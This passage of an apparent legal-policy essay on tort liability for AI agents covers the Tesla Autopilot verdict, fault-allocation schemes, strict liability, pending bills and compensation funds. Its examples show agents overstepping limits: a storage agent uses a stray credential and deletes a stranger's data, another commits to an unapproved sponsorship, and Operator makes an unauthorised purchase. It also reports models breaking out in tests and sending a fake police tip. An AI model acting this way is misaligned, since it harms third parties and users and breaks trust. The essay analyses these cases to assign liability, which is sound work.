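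In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to McGee. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. McGee had settled with the victims separately, and Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to *Tesla challenges $243 million verdict in Autopilot death trial*. Under joint rather than several liability, Tesla could also have owed the other $86 million in compensatory damages, less some credit for McGee's settlement.

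The claimants had named three missing safeguards: software that would have stopped drivers using Autopilot on that kind of road, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla's appeal, replies that none of these was customary in 2019. It also argues that braking for objects outside the lane would make cars stop for threats that don't exist. Its best point is that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, and that an ordinary buyer would not expect the car to take over again.

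Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. This argument is weak if a jury accepts the claim about the camera, because such a camera addresses the danger of a driver who stops watching the road. Comparative fault let the jurors attribute most of the responsibility to McGee's recklessness without treating it as a complete defence.

The fault percentages also affect the punitive damages. Florida generally caps these at three times compensatory damages. Tesla wants the court to count only the compensatory damages awarded against it, which it puts at $42.3 million, making the cap about $127 million. If the court counted the full $129 million, the cap would be $387 million and the punitive award would stand. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla also relies on a pre-trial agreement about the cap. Tesla's motion also asked the court to limit punitive damages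 to the size of its compensatory share, and to cut the total compensatory award to $69 million, which would reduce that share to roughly $23 million.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, Electrek reports, Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama and Georgia, asked that court to overturn the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company has done nothing to deserve punishment when the jury holds someone else primarily responsible. That doesn't follow, because a company can behave badly even if someone else behaves worse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The court may never rule on it, because Tesla sometimes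 settles. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported one such settlement in September.

A deployer should be careful about citing the 67%. McGee was supposed to be watching the road and had his foot on the accelerator, whereas the user in the storage example set a harmless goal and then had nothing to control. A closer parallel to McGee would be a user who switched off the confirmation step and told the agent to hurry. Tesla had also both built the driving system and sold the car, so the jury never had to divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer.

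### Sorting the harmful step

Section 8 leaves so much to the jury that several scholars have proposed more structured methods. *Acting with AI* would have courts classify the particular step that did the harm, using the log. The judge asks four questions:

- Did a human set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of subgoals and actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the permissions the agent had?
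- Did the step cross a high-risk boundary, for example by being irreversible or affecting outsiders, without confirmation?

If the chain is intact, the court treats the user like someone who hires an independent contractor, and so the user is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. If the agent has substituted its own goal, the court treats the step like an employee's frolic. The user is again not liable, and the developer becomes strictly liable for a defective design.

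In one of the paper's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a 24,000 Swiss franc sponsorship. The sponsorship was a means to his goal, so he resembles the contractor's customer. Whoever let the agent negotiate without a spending cap should bear most of the responsibility.

The storage example has the same result. The user set a goal, the agent used a credential without permission while looking for savings, and the deletion was irreversible. The user would owe nothing unless they had knowingly approved such methods, for instance by choosing an autonomous mode after a clear and specific warning. The user's 10% share would therefore probably fall to zero.

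This is a sensible way to treat an ordinary user, but the contractor analogy has a gap. A human contractor who does harm is liable, so the victim has someone to sue. With no contractor to pay, the paper moves the liability to "the developer or deployer". That wording leaves open the hardest question in the storage example, which is how the two divide $900,000 or more. Knowing whether the agent was still pursuing its task doesn't help much, because the user usually escapes liability either way and the answer mainly affects whether the claimant must prove carelessness.

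### Drawing a graph of responsibility

A graph could at least distinguish the developer's role from the deployer's. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose one with a node for each person, company and AI system, and an arrow wherever one influences another. Each arrow is weighted heavy, moderate or light. An AI system can never be liable, so a court would use its node only to trace responsibility back to humans and companies.

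Three kinds of evidence determine the weights. The system's goals stand in for intent, its ability to predict consequences for foresight, and its safeguards for care. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a research agent that harvests copyrighted material. The developer gets a large weight because it rewarded the agent for collecting data quickly, the agent's logs contained warnings of probable infringement, and the only safeguard was a list of known pirate sites. A user who innocently asked for a market report gets a small weight, but the weight is large if the user told the agent to get around a competitor's access restrictions.

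In the storage example, the developer's arrow would be heavy because of the test results, and the deployer's would be heavy because it left out the confirmation step. The user's would be light. These weights seem right, but a court needs percentages. Mukherjee and Chang would accept any scale. With three points for heavy and one for light, the developer and the deployer would each bear about 43% and the user 14%. With five points for heavy and one for light, the developer and the deployer would each bear about 45% and the user 9%. The change of scale alone would reduce what the user owes from about $143,000 to $91,000.

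The graph works better as a way of organising evidence. Using it requires the parties to set out what each company knew and did, which is close to the first factor in section 8. It helps less with the second, since Mukherjee and Chang leave factual causation outside the framework. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which then dragged her about 20 feet. In discussing this accident, Mukherjee and Chang treat the link between Cruise and its software as decisive and compare its design with safer ones. A jury would still have to decide how much of her injury and of the responsibility to assign to the driver who hit her first, and it could not work that out from an arrow marked "heavy".

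### Levels of autonomy

Under British law on self-driving vehicles, the person in the car stops being responsible once the car drives itself. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) adapts this rule to AI agents, using a five-level scale of autonomy. At the lowest level, the agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user is mainly responsible. At the highest, it pursues open-ended goals with little human involvement, and the developer bears most of the responsibility.

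The storage agent is probably at level 4, because it decides how to do the job and can reach systems outside the user's account. At that level the user would owe little. If the deployer adds an approval box before each deletion, the agent might drop to level 3, where the user is still "in charge" and would owe much more. A difference of one level could therefore decide who pays most of a $1,000,000 claim. Interface puts the point where responsibility starts to move at level 3 in its summary but at level 4 in its main discussion.

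The approval box also shows how a deployer could exploit such a scale. Interface expresses hope that companies would add real controls to reduce their liability. A deployer could instead add a box that it knows users will click without reading, and then argue that the user was in charge. Courts would have to ask whether the user could actually have stopped the deletion, and they would then have little need for the level.

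Interface also recognises that users who expect to escape liability may run highly autonomous agents carelessly, so it would keep them responsible for choosing and overseeing the agent. The comparison with vehicles leaves out that the British scheme relies on the state authorising a self-driving vehicle before it goes on the road, and on an insurer paying the victim first and then recovering the money from whoever was responsible. Agents have no equivalent of either. The scale also groups model developers with the companies that build products on their models, so it can't inform the split between 50% and 40%.

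### What the developer told the deployer

Herbosch offers the most useful idea for that split. He argues that an outsider who never chose to deal with the AI system should have a claim against both the developer and the deployer, and that the deployer's share should grow with its understanding of the system. He uses "deployer" to mean whoever decides to rely on the system, such as a doctor who uses an AI tool to read scans. In the storage example, that definition fits the deployer and, to a lesser extent, the user.

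If the deployer had ignored a plain warning from the developer about stray credentials, then on Herbosch's approach its share should rise, perhaps from 40% to 60%, and the developer's should fall to 30%. If the developer had withheld its test results, the deployer's share should fall well below 40%. The user's share would depend on whether the deployer had passed the warning on.

Herbosch gives no formula, so those numbers are only illustrations. His approach is still easier to apply than the others, because a court can read what the developer sent and when. It also fits section 8, which already counts awareness of the risk. But a developer could bury one important warning among three hundred trivial ones. A court should therefore ask what a competent deployer would have learned from the documents, and should be reluctant to shift responsibility for a flaw that the developer could have fixed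 cheaply.

Herbosch worries that full liability could discourage AI systems that benefit people who don't pay for them, such as safer cars that reduce accidents for everyone. But lower damages would leave victims to pay for the public's benefit. He suggests using subsidies or insurance to cover part of the loss instead. The argument is plausible for drug research but much less so for an agent that reduces storage bills, because the customer gets most of the benefit.

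### Contracts that move the loss

Companies may end up paying different shares of the damages than the judgment assigns, because their contracts can redistribute the money. Interface observes that firms further down the supply chain often bear too much of the legal burden, since they have little power to negotiate.

Suppose the developer's terms limit its liability to the deployer to the fees paid over the past year, which were $60,000. The third party sues the deployer in a state with joint and several liability and collects the full $1,000,000. The deployer recovers $100,000 from the user. It would normally recover $500,000 from the developer as contribution, but if the limit covers such claims, it recovers only $60,000. The deployer then bears $840,000 of a loss for which the jury held it 40% responsible.

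An indemnity clause can shift even more. If the deployer has promised to cover any claim arising from its product, the developer can demand repayment of whatever it pays the third party. The deployer would then bear its own 40% and the developer's 50%. American courts often require clear wording before they let a company be indemnified for its own negligence, and many refuse when the conduct was grossly negligent or deliberate. Consumers who use an agent have more protection than businesses, particularly in Europe and the United Kingdom.

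None of these terms binds the third party, so it can still sue the developer directly for whatever the developer owes under state law. An indemnity is also worthless if the company that gave it is bankrupt, so if the deployer fails, a developer facing joint and several liability pays $833,333 whatever the contract says. A developer that shifts all its risk to small deployers may therefore be less protected than it expects, unless it also requires them to carry insurance.

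Under the European directive, a manufacturer can agree by contract not to seek repayment from a small company whose software it built into its product. The victim can still sue that company.

### When several firms' agents share a job

To assign percentages of fault, a jury has to know who did what. Suppose the user's assistant, run by firm A, passes the storage job to a cost-cutting agent run by firm B, which hires a clean-up agent from firm C, and the data disappears. All three agents had access to the credential through a shared session, and the logs show only that it was used in that session.

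If the court knows that just one of the three firms was careless but not which one, each has about a one-in-three chance of being responsible, and the third party loses against all of them. *Summers v. Tice* (1948) can help the victim in some cases. Two hunters in California had carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not show whose gun it came from. The Supreme Court of California held both liable unless one could prove that he had not caused the injury. The Restatement (Third) has a similar rule, but the victim must normally sue everyone who might have caused the harm and prove that each of them exposed the victim to the risk through wrongful conduct. The rule would help if all three firms had let their agents delete data without confirmation, but not if firm B had taken proper care or the chain included a fourth agent whose owner nobody can identify.

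The third party may not need to know which agent sent the final command. Firm A may have been careless in passing the job to agents it knew nothing about, and whoever opened the session may have been careless in sharing a credential with everyone in it. If the loss would not have happened without those mistakes, each is a cause of it no matter which agent acted, and the jury can assign percentages under section 8 in the ordinary way. A good lawyer would start with the decisions about access, because they are usually better documented than the agents' actions.

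*Acting with AI* proposes that a court should hold missing logs against the company that controlled them, and could shift the burden of proof to that company. For example, if firms A and B kept complete records and firm C kept none, C would have to show that its agent was not responsible. The rule is attractive because the third party could never have kept those records. But it can still blame the wrong firm, since a company with no logs may just be small and disorganised, and the agent that deleted the data may belong to another firm whose tidy records omit the deletion.

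## Liability without proof of fault

Most of the third party's difficulties so far come from having to prove that somebody was careless or that a design was defective. American courts waive that requirement for a few activities and for some animals. Several proposals in Congress would do the same for victims of AI systems, and one would protect some developers from being sued at all.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

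In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a new mill reservoir in Lancashire burst into disused mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's colliery. The House of Lords held the mill's owner liable although he had not been careless himself. American courts developed the same idea for blasting, and it now appears in section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts. Anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is strictly liable for the physical harm it causes. An activity counts as abnormally dangerous only if it meets all of these conditions:

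- it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm;
- the risk remains even when everyone involved takes reasonable care;
- the activity is not in common usage.

Many states still follow the Restatement (Second), under which a judge weighs six factors, including the activity's value to the community. Ryan Calo predicts that courts will spare technology they consider useful. His prediction fits the Restatement (Second) better than the Restatement (Third), which does not include usefulness among its conditions.

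The result also depends on which activity the court examines. The table covers running an ordinary agent like the one in the storage example, releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models), and testing such a model's hacking skills with its safeguards off.

| Condition | Running an ordinary agent | Releasing a frontier model | Hacking tests without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
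| Foreseeable risk | Met | Met | Met |
| Highly significant risk of physical harm | Probably not met | Arguable | Arguable |
| Risk remains despite reasonable care | Arguable | Arguable | Probably not met |
| Not in common usage | Not met, or soon won't be | Arguable | Met |

Foreseeability is easy to show after the incidents of 2026, but the size of the risk is harder to show. A risk can be highly significant because accidents are frequent or very severe. On the invented figures, one storage job in 100,000 ends in a deletion, and the Restatement defines physical harm as harm to people, land and tangible property only. The company that lost its data might therefore fail to show a highly significant risk of physical harm, while the clinic's patient would not.

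For frontier models, the argument depends on how severe the harm could be. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model law from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, gives the example of an AI system that helps someone develop a bioweapon. Even a small chance of mass death could count as a highly significant risk if a court accepted the evidence for it.

But that would not help the third party, because strict liability covers only the risks that make an activity abnormally dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (Washington, 1954), blasting more than two miles away frightened mother mink on a farm, and they killed their young. The court refused to apply strict liability because blasting is considered so dangerous for its flying debris and shaking ground. A court that called frontier models abnormally dangerous because of the risk of bioweapons could likewise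 refuse to apply strict liability to a deleted storage volume.

The most contested condition is whether reasonable care removes the risk. Judge Posner explained the condition's purpose in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), after a toxic chemical leaked from a tank car near Chicago. He refused to make the chemical's manufacturer strictly liable for shipping it, because the leak probably happened when somebody failed to look after the car, and negligence law is adequate for accidents that care can prevent. Developers could make the same argument about the break-ins of 2026. Anthropic believes that its four break-ins would not have happened in a properly isolated environment, which counts against strict liability for hacking tests even though very few companies run them.

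The best evidence on the other side is that safeguards sometimes fail. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel 2025), a policy report for Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives the example of OpenAI's agent Operator, which spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs. The reporter had logged it in to his grocery account but had never authorised it to buy anything, and OpenAI had built in a safeguard meant to require his permission. Haykel infers that agents can do harm even without grossly negligent design. That is true, but section 20 requires the risk to be highly significant even after everyone has taken *reasonable* care, and avoiding gross negligence is a much lower standard.

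Strict liability probably doesn't cover ordinary agents, because they are in common usage. Driving kills far more people than blasting does, but courts apply negligence to drivers because nearly everyone drives. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that banks, retailers and airlines already use agents for a widening range of work. Only a few companies train frontier models, but those companies could argue that the same is true of transmitting electricity, which the Restatement's drafters treat as being in common usage because its wires reach almost every home.

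Section 20 is therefore a weak basis for the third party's claim. It might one day support a claim over a catastrophe, which is how the Future of Life Institute wants to use it.

### Dangerous animals and straying cattle

The owner of a wild animal, such as a tiger, is strictly liable for the injuries its wildness causes. Under the common law, the owner of any other animal is strictly liable only if they know, or have reason to know, that it has a dangerous tendency abnormal for its kind. Lawyers call this the "one free bite" rule, though many states have replaced it with stricter statutes for dogs.

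The comparison appeals to people who write about AI because an animal, like an agent, acts without instructions and cannot pay damages. A developer or deployer that had seen its agent use stray credentials would know of the tendency, as a dog's owner does after a first bite. But the tendency must also be abnormal for the animal's kind. A bull is dangerous, but no more so than other bulls, so this rule does not make its owner strictly liable. Similarly, if every leading model used credentials it found, each company could argue that its own was behaving normally, so the claim would weaken as the flaw became more common.

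The animal rules also make the animal's owner or keeper liable, not its breeder. In the storage example, that suggests the deployer or the user would be liable. A developer that runs the model on its own servers might count as a keeper, but one that has published the model for anyone to download is more like a breeder.

The rule for straying cattle fits the facts better. If cattle wander onto a neighbour's land and eat the crops, their owner is strictly liable for the damage, even if the cattle had never strayed before. The storage agent similarly entered an account it had no right to enter and damaged what it found there. In parts of the American West, however, where open grazing was valuable, legislatures required farmers to fence cattle out if they wanted compensation. The third party might also have secured its account better, so a legislature that adopted the cattle rule for agents would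 have to decide whether compensation should depend on such precautions.

These are analogies, and a judge would need a reason to extend rules about livestock to software. But they show that the common law has long imposed strict liability for ordinary property damage, not only for catastrophes.

### The argument for making developers pay

Supporters of strict liability for developers rely on four main premises:

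1. The developer controls the risk.
2. Victims cannot see inside the model, so they cannot prove what went wrong.
3. Some risk remains when everyone takes reasonable care, and someone has to bear it.
4. Whoever profits from an activity should pay for the harm it does.

**Control.** Only the developer can change the model's tendencies. But the deployer decides what the agent may access, and its confirmation step prevents far more deletions than the developer's extra training. If the developer alone had to pay, each deployer could drop the step and save $40,000 a year. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else bears the loss. The developer could require confirmation in its contracts and charge careless deployers more, but it would have to monitor thousands of customers. A law could also let it recover part of the money from a careless deployer.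 This premise supports a claim against the developer, but not exempting everyone else.

Developers have the least control over open-weight models. The weights are the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards. The developer cannot monitor or recall those copies. Under the Future of Life Institute's proposal, the developer would remain strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or modified version. The justification is that the developer chose to give up control. That is fair if the released model was already dangerous, but less fair if a stranger spent months making it so. Developers might also stop publishing weights altogether, which would hurt researchers and small companies that had done nothing wrong.

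The Future of Life Institute calls proof of negligence or defect "an impossible burden" for victims when the developer holds all the evidence. A court accepted a similar argument in *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (Washington, 1972), after petrol from a runaway tanker trailer exploded and killed a 17-year-old driver. It imposed strict liability partly because such explosions tend to destroy the evidence of their cause. After an agent deletes data, there is usually still a log and a model that engineers can run again. A court can order the developer to hand over both and presume a defect if the developer refuses, as the new European directive provides. The victim's lack of access to evidence is therefore a better argument for shifting the burden of proof than for removing the need to show fault. Even under strict liability, the victim would still have to prove whose model deleted the data.

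Even if every deployer installs the confirmation step, victims still bear $5 million in losses a year. Strict liability moves that loss to a company that can insure against it. The usual objection is that the company's exposure has no limit, because every copy of a model has the same flaws. The 5 million storage jobs a year come to about 13,700 a day. If a bad update made 1% of one day's jobs end in a deletion, the developer would owe about $137 million, and few insurers like to cover losses that arrive all at once.

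Legislatures can make a business easier to insure by capping its liability, but victims or taxpayers then bear any losses above the cap. Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has limited what American nuclear operators owe for an accident and required them to arrange cover up to a set amount.

A developer profits from selling access to its model, so it seems fair that it should also bear the losses the model causes to strangers. But users also gain, through lower bills, and the public may too. Strict liability could lead developers to raise prices, delay releases or abandon useful products, and small developers that cannot get insurance might leave the market.

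With the confirmation step used everywhere, the expected loss is $1 a job. The step already takes $2 worth of the user's time. A developer could add the extra dollar to its price, and a user who would give up the agent over a dollar gains little from it. The objection is stronger for a model that helps to discover medicines, because most of the people who benefit will never pay the developer. Strict liability might stop such work even if the work did far more good than harm.

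Together, the premises make a good case that a company connected with the agent should pay for accidents nobody could prevent. The case for always making the developer pay is weaker, particularly when the deployer could have taken precautions more cheaply and had enough money to pay.

### Bessent, Sacks and the Senate hearing

Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. President Trump has also said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand.

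Bessent told Congress that creators should be liable for what they build. Taken literally, this describes strict liability, which existing law mostly does not impose on them. The administration says legislation is unnecessary, but it would need legislation to make creators liable in this way.

On 9 October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Stanciuc reports that the warning followed Anthropic's admission that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. The Force said that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" but did not specify the consequences. A victim cannot sue on the basis of such a statement. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is still unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing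 to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell models to do.

Senators had debated the same question on 30 September. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired the hearing and disagreed openly with his party's leadership. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes him describing agents as a product and saying that their makers should be responsible if they build one recklessly and it shuts down a hospital's emergency room or a bank. Most of the other Republicans on the subcommittee worried more about competition. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst warned against falling behind China, a national-security version of the objection that liability reduces innovation.

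The day before, AI executives had signed a statement of safety values at the White House, and Trump called the statement "morally binding". Andy Kim, the leading Democrat on the subcommittee, doubted that voluntary commitments would be enough. They would be of little use to the third party, because courts do not enforce moral obligations.

Paul Ohm gave the most useful reply to the administration, partly because he agreed with some of its position. He thought existing law could already support civil claims, but he also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. These positions are consistent because existing law can hold a company liable for leaving out an obvious precaution, and a new statute would cover cases in which nobody left one out.

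Another witness, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety group Apollo Research, recommended preserving the reasoning that agents write as they work. These records would help claimants under any of these rules, since even strict liability requires them to show what the agent did.

### What the proposals would do

Congress had passed none of the following proposals by early December 2026. Any bill it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse unless someone reintroduces it. The table applies each proposal to the storage example.

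| Proposal | Status | Who would pay the $1,000,000 | Main defences left |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act | Draft, October 2026 | The developer | Its model did not cause the loss |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced September 2026 | The developer or the user, if at fault | It was not at fault |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, December 2026 | The developer | Its model did not cause the loss |
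| AI LEAD Act | Introduced 2025 | The developer and probably the deployer, if the agent was defective | The agent was not defective |
| Future of Life Institute's model law | Published July 2026 for legislators to adopt | Nobody, under this law | The loss is too small |
| RISE Act | Introduced June 2025 | Whoever existing law makes liable | All existing defences |

#### The CLAIM Act and the SAFE AI Act

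Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. Wu reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026), and Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they took reasonable care. The third party could therefore recover from the developer without proving that the extra training was worth its cost. The developer could presumably still blame the third party for its poor backups, as defendants usually can in other strict-liability cases.

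The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, is mainly a regulatory bill. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill includes safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, and would let states adopt stronger protections. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

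That wording describes the storage example almost exactly, but it also raises the question of whose intention counts. If the user had ordered the break-in, the developer could say that the user intended the action. The bill is about frontier models, so the third party might have no claim under it if the deployer had built its agent on an older or smaller model. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

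#### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley's bill with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would still require fault, though accounts of it differ. Roll Call reported that Hawley planned to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, whereas Stanciuc says a developer would have to pay if it had not taken reasonable steps to restrict its models' ability to hack. In *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, Graham (2026) wrote on 1 October that the senators had already introduced the bill and that it would cover both criminal and civil liability for hacking.

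Whether the bill requires recklessness or only a lack of reasonable care could decide the case. A developer that saw its model use stray credentials in tests and released it anyway might well be reckless, but a deployer that never thought about credentials was careless at most. If the standard is recklessness, the third party would do better to sue that deployer for ordinary negligence under state law. The bill would still fill a gap, since the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies only if someone intended the access.

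Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes an earlier Senate discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act from March, as also placing a duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. The bill would help the third party establish that it was owed a duty of care, which is uncertain when the only loss is data.

#### The AI LEAD Act

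Hawley has also sponsored a stricter bill with the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, which would treat AI systems as products under federal law and end the argument about whether software is a service. Drug and Device Law Blog (2025), which is written for lawyers who defend manufacturers, lists the bill's four grounds for suing a developer: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. A developer cannot defeat the strict liability claim by showing that it took care, but the claimant still has to prove the defect. The bill is therefore closer to existing product liability than to a rule that developers pay whenever their models cause harm.

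The Senate Judiciary Committee's official summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies the system. The company that built the storage agent on someone else's model probably designed a system, so it would be a developer too. A deployer is anyone who uses or operates the system, which would include the user.

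A court would then have to dismiss the user from the case if the developer was solvent and within the court's reach, unless the user had substantially modified the agent or intentionally misused it. But if the developer was insolvent or could not be brought to court, the user could be held liable in its place, and might owe the full $1,000,000 without having been careless. The user would have a right to claim the money back from the developer, but an insolvent developer might be unable to pay. This protects victims at the expense of customers, who had little chance to judge either the model or the developer's finances.

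The third party might also be unable to sue under the bill. According to its summary, the bill allows lawsuits by the federal and state attorneys general, an individual, or a class of individuals. In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the Supreme Court held that "individual" in another statute meant a human being, not an organisation. The bill's headings do refer to harm to a "business or consumer", so a court might read the term more broadly. Otherwise, a company that lost its data would need an attorney general to sue, or would have to rely on state law.

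The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability between a developer and a deployer. This might invalidate the $60,000 cap that left the deployer bearing $840,000 in the earlier example. The bill would apply to any lawsuit that began after its enactment, even if the harm happened before, so it could cover the incidents of 2026.

#### A law for catastrophes only

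The Future of Life Institute's model law is the strictest of these proposals and the narrowest. It would make frontier developers strictly liable without proof of a defect and bar the defence that the model acted on its own. It would exempt deployers and users, and void contracts that forced them to reimburse a developer. But the law would apply only if an event, or a series of events over 12 months, killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure, or caused at least $1 billion in property damage.

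The storage example falls far short of the threshold. Fifty such deletions in a year would total $50 million, so a model would have to cause a thousand before the law applied, assuming that data counted as property. The Institute leaves smaller losses to existing law. The threshold addresses the objection that strict liability would burden useful everyday products, and it fits the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities better than a general rule would, but it excludes nearly every accident of the kind that has actually happened.

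The definition of a frontier model is another limit, since it covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. As training methods improve, a developer may be able to build an equally dangerous model with fewer calculations.

#### The RISE Act's safe harbour

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, takes the opposite approach by proposing a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Under her Senate bill, *S. 2081* (2025), a developer would be immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a technical description of the model and the specification that governs its behaviour, and tell professionals about its known failures. It would lose the immunity if it was reckless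 or committed wilful misconduct, and for any harm caused by failing to update those documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure.

The bill would not cover the storage example, because the user was reducing its own costs. If an accountant had instead used the agent to reduce a client's costs, the immunity would cover errors made in that work, and its wording does not limit it to claims by the client. The third party could then lose its claim against the developer, even though it had never seen the documents that qualified the developer for immunity and could not have used them.

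Disclosure reasonably justifies immunity from claims by professionals, who can read a list of known failures and decide whether to rely on the product, but it is a poor reason to take away a stranger's claim. A better rule would limit the immunity to claims by the professional and the client.

### Compensation without a defendant

Haykel calls tort liability the stick, immunity in return for audits or disclosure the carrot, and no-fault compensation the net. A no-fault fund pays victims without deciding who was to blame. In the storage example, the third party would have to show that an agent had deleted its data and what the data was worth, without having to choose among the developer, the deployer and the user or hire an expert on how models learn.

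In the 1980s, lawsuits were driving vaccine manufacturers out of the American market, so Congress set up a fund to compensate people injured by vaccines. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease it prevents, pays for the fund. People who believe that a covered vaccine injured them must apply to the fund before they can sue the manufacturer. An official table lists injuries and the time within which each must appear. If a case matches the table, the vaccine is presumed to be the cause.

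A table like that would be hard to write for agents. Doctors can describe the few serious reactions a vaccine may cause, whereas an agent might delete files, buy eggs or cancel a stranger's gym class. A fund could begin with a short list of recognisable events, such as an agent deleting data it had no right to access. Companies would still dispute some claims, because a business that lost its data through its own mistake would have a reason to blame an agent.

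A levy on each job could finance the fund. On the invented figures, the levy would have to be $10 a job if nobody took precautions, or $1 if everyone used the confirmation step, plus the cost of running the fund. A flat levy would charge a careful deployer as much as a careless one, so the fund would need to vary the rate or recover its payments from companies at fault. Recovering payments would bring back the arguments about fault, but only after the victim had been paid, and between parties better able to afford a dispute.

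Such a fund could replace lawsuits, as New Zealand's accident scheme has largely done for personal injuries since 1974, or it could cover only the cases that lawsuits cannot reach. The British Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers finance, does the latter by compensating people injured by uninsured or untraceable drivers. An equivalent for agents would pay the third party if the deployer was bankrupt, or if the agent had vanished and nobody could find out who ran it. Under this narrower scheme, careless companies that can pay would still be answerable in court.

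## How each rule changes a developer's reasons to invest in alignment

A compensation fund can pay the third party in the storage example, but it gives the developer little reason to build a model that leaves other people's credentials alone. Liability might give the developer a stronger reason, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. The liability rule affects how strong that reason is and what kind of prevention the company chooses.

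### A model of care

Suppose a developer spends x dollars on safety before releasing a model, and a harm of H dollars then occurs with probability p(x). More spending lowers the probability. Society bears the cost of the precautions as well as the accidents, so the best choice of x makes this total as small as possible:

x + p(x)H

*A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* describes how economists such as Steven Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky extended an early version of this framework by the economist Brown.

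Let H be the $1,000,000 loss in the storage example. The developer has three options, again with invented figures. Each risk below is the chance of one deletion over the life of a release, whereas the earlier figures were rates per job. Doing nothing leaves a 10% risk. Routine checks, such as a standard set of tests before release, cost $15,000 and lower the risk to 6%. Deeper alignment work, such as training the model across many situations to ignore any credential that nobody gave it, costs $50,000 and lowers the risk to 2%. The last three columns of the table show what the developer expects to pay under each rule, including its safety spending.

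| Developer's choice | Total cost to society | Full strict liability | Fixed 50% strict share | Negligence, if courts can verify only routine checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Routine checks | $75,000 | $75,000 | $45,000 | $15,000 |
| Deeper alignment work | $70,000 | $70,000 | $60,000 | $50,000 |

Under full strict liability, the developer's costs match society's, so it chooses the deeper work.

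A developer that owes a fixed 50% share of the loss, whether or not anyone was careless, stops at routine checks. Going further costs another $35,000 and prevents $40,000 of expected loss, but the developer saves only $20,000 of that. The deeper work pays off only if the developer's share exceeds 87.5%. Economists call this dilution. It also occurs when victims do not sue. If a fifth of them never find out whose agent deleted their data, full strict liability works like an 80% share, and the developer again stops at routine checks.

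Under negligence, a developer's reasons to invest in alignment depend on what a court can verify. An expert can confirm that the developer ran a standard set of tests, but may be unable to say what a more ambitious training programme would have achieved. If the court therefore requires only the tests, a developer that has run them pays nothing for the remaining 6% risk. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, makes this a main argument for strict liability, since negligence requires only well-established safety practices and nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliable.

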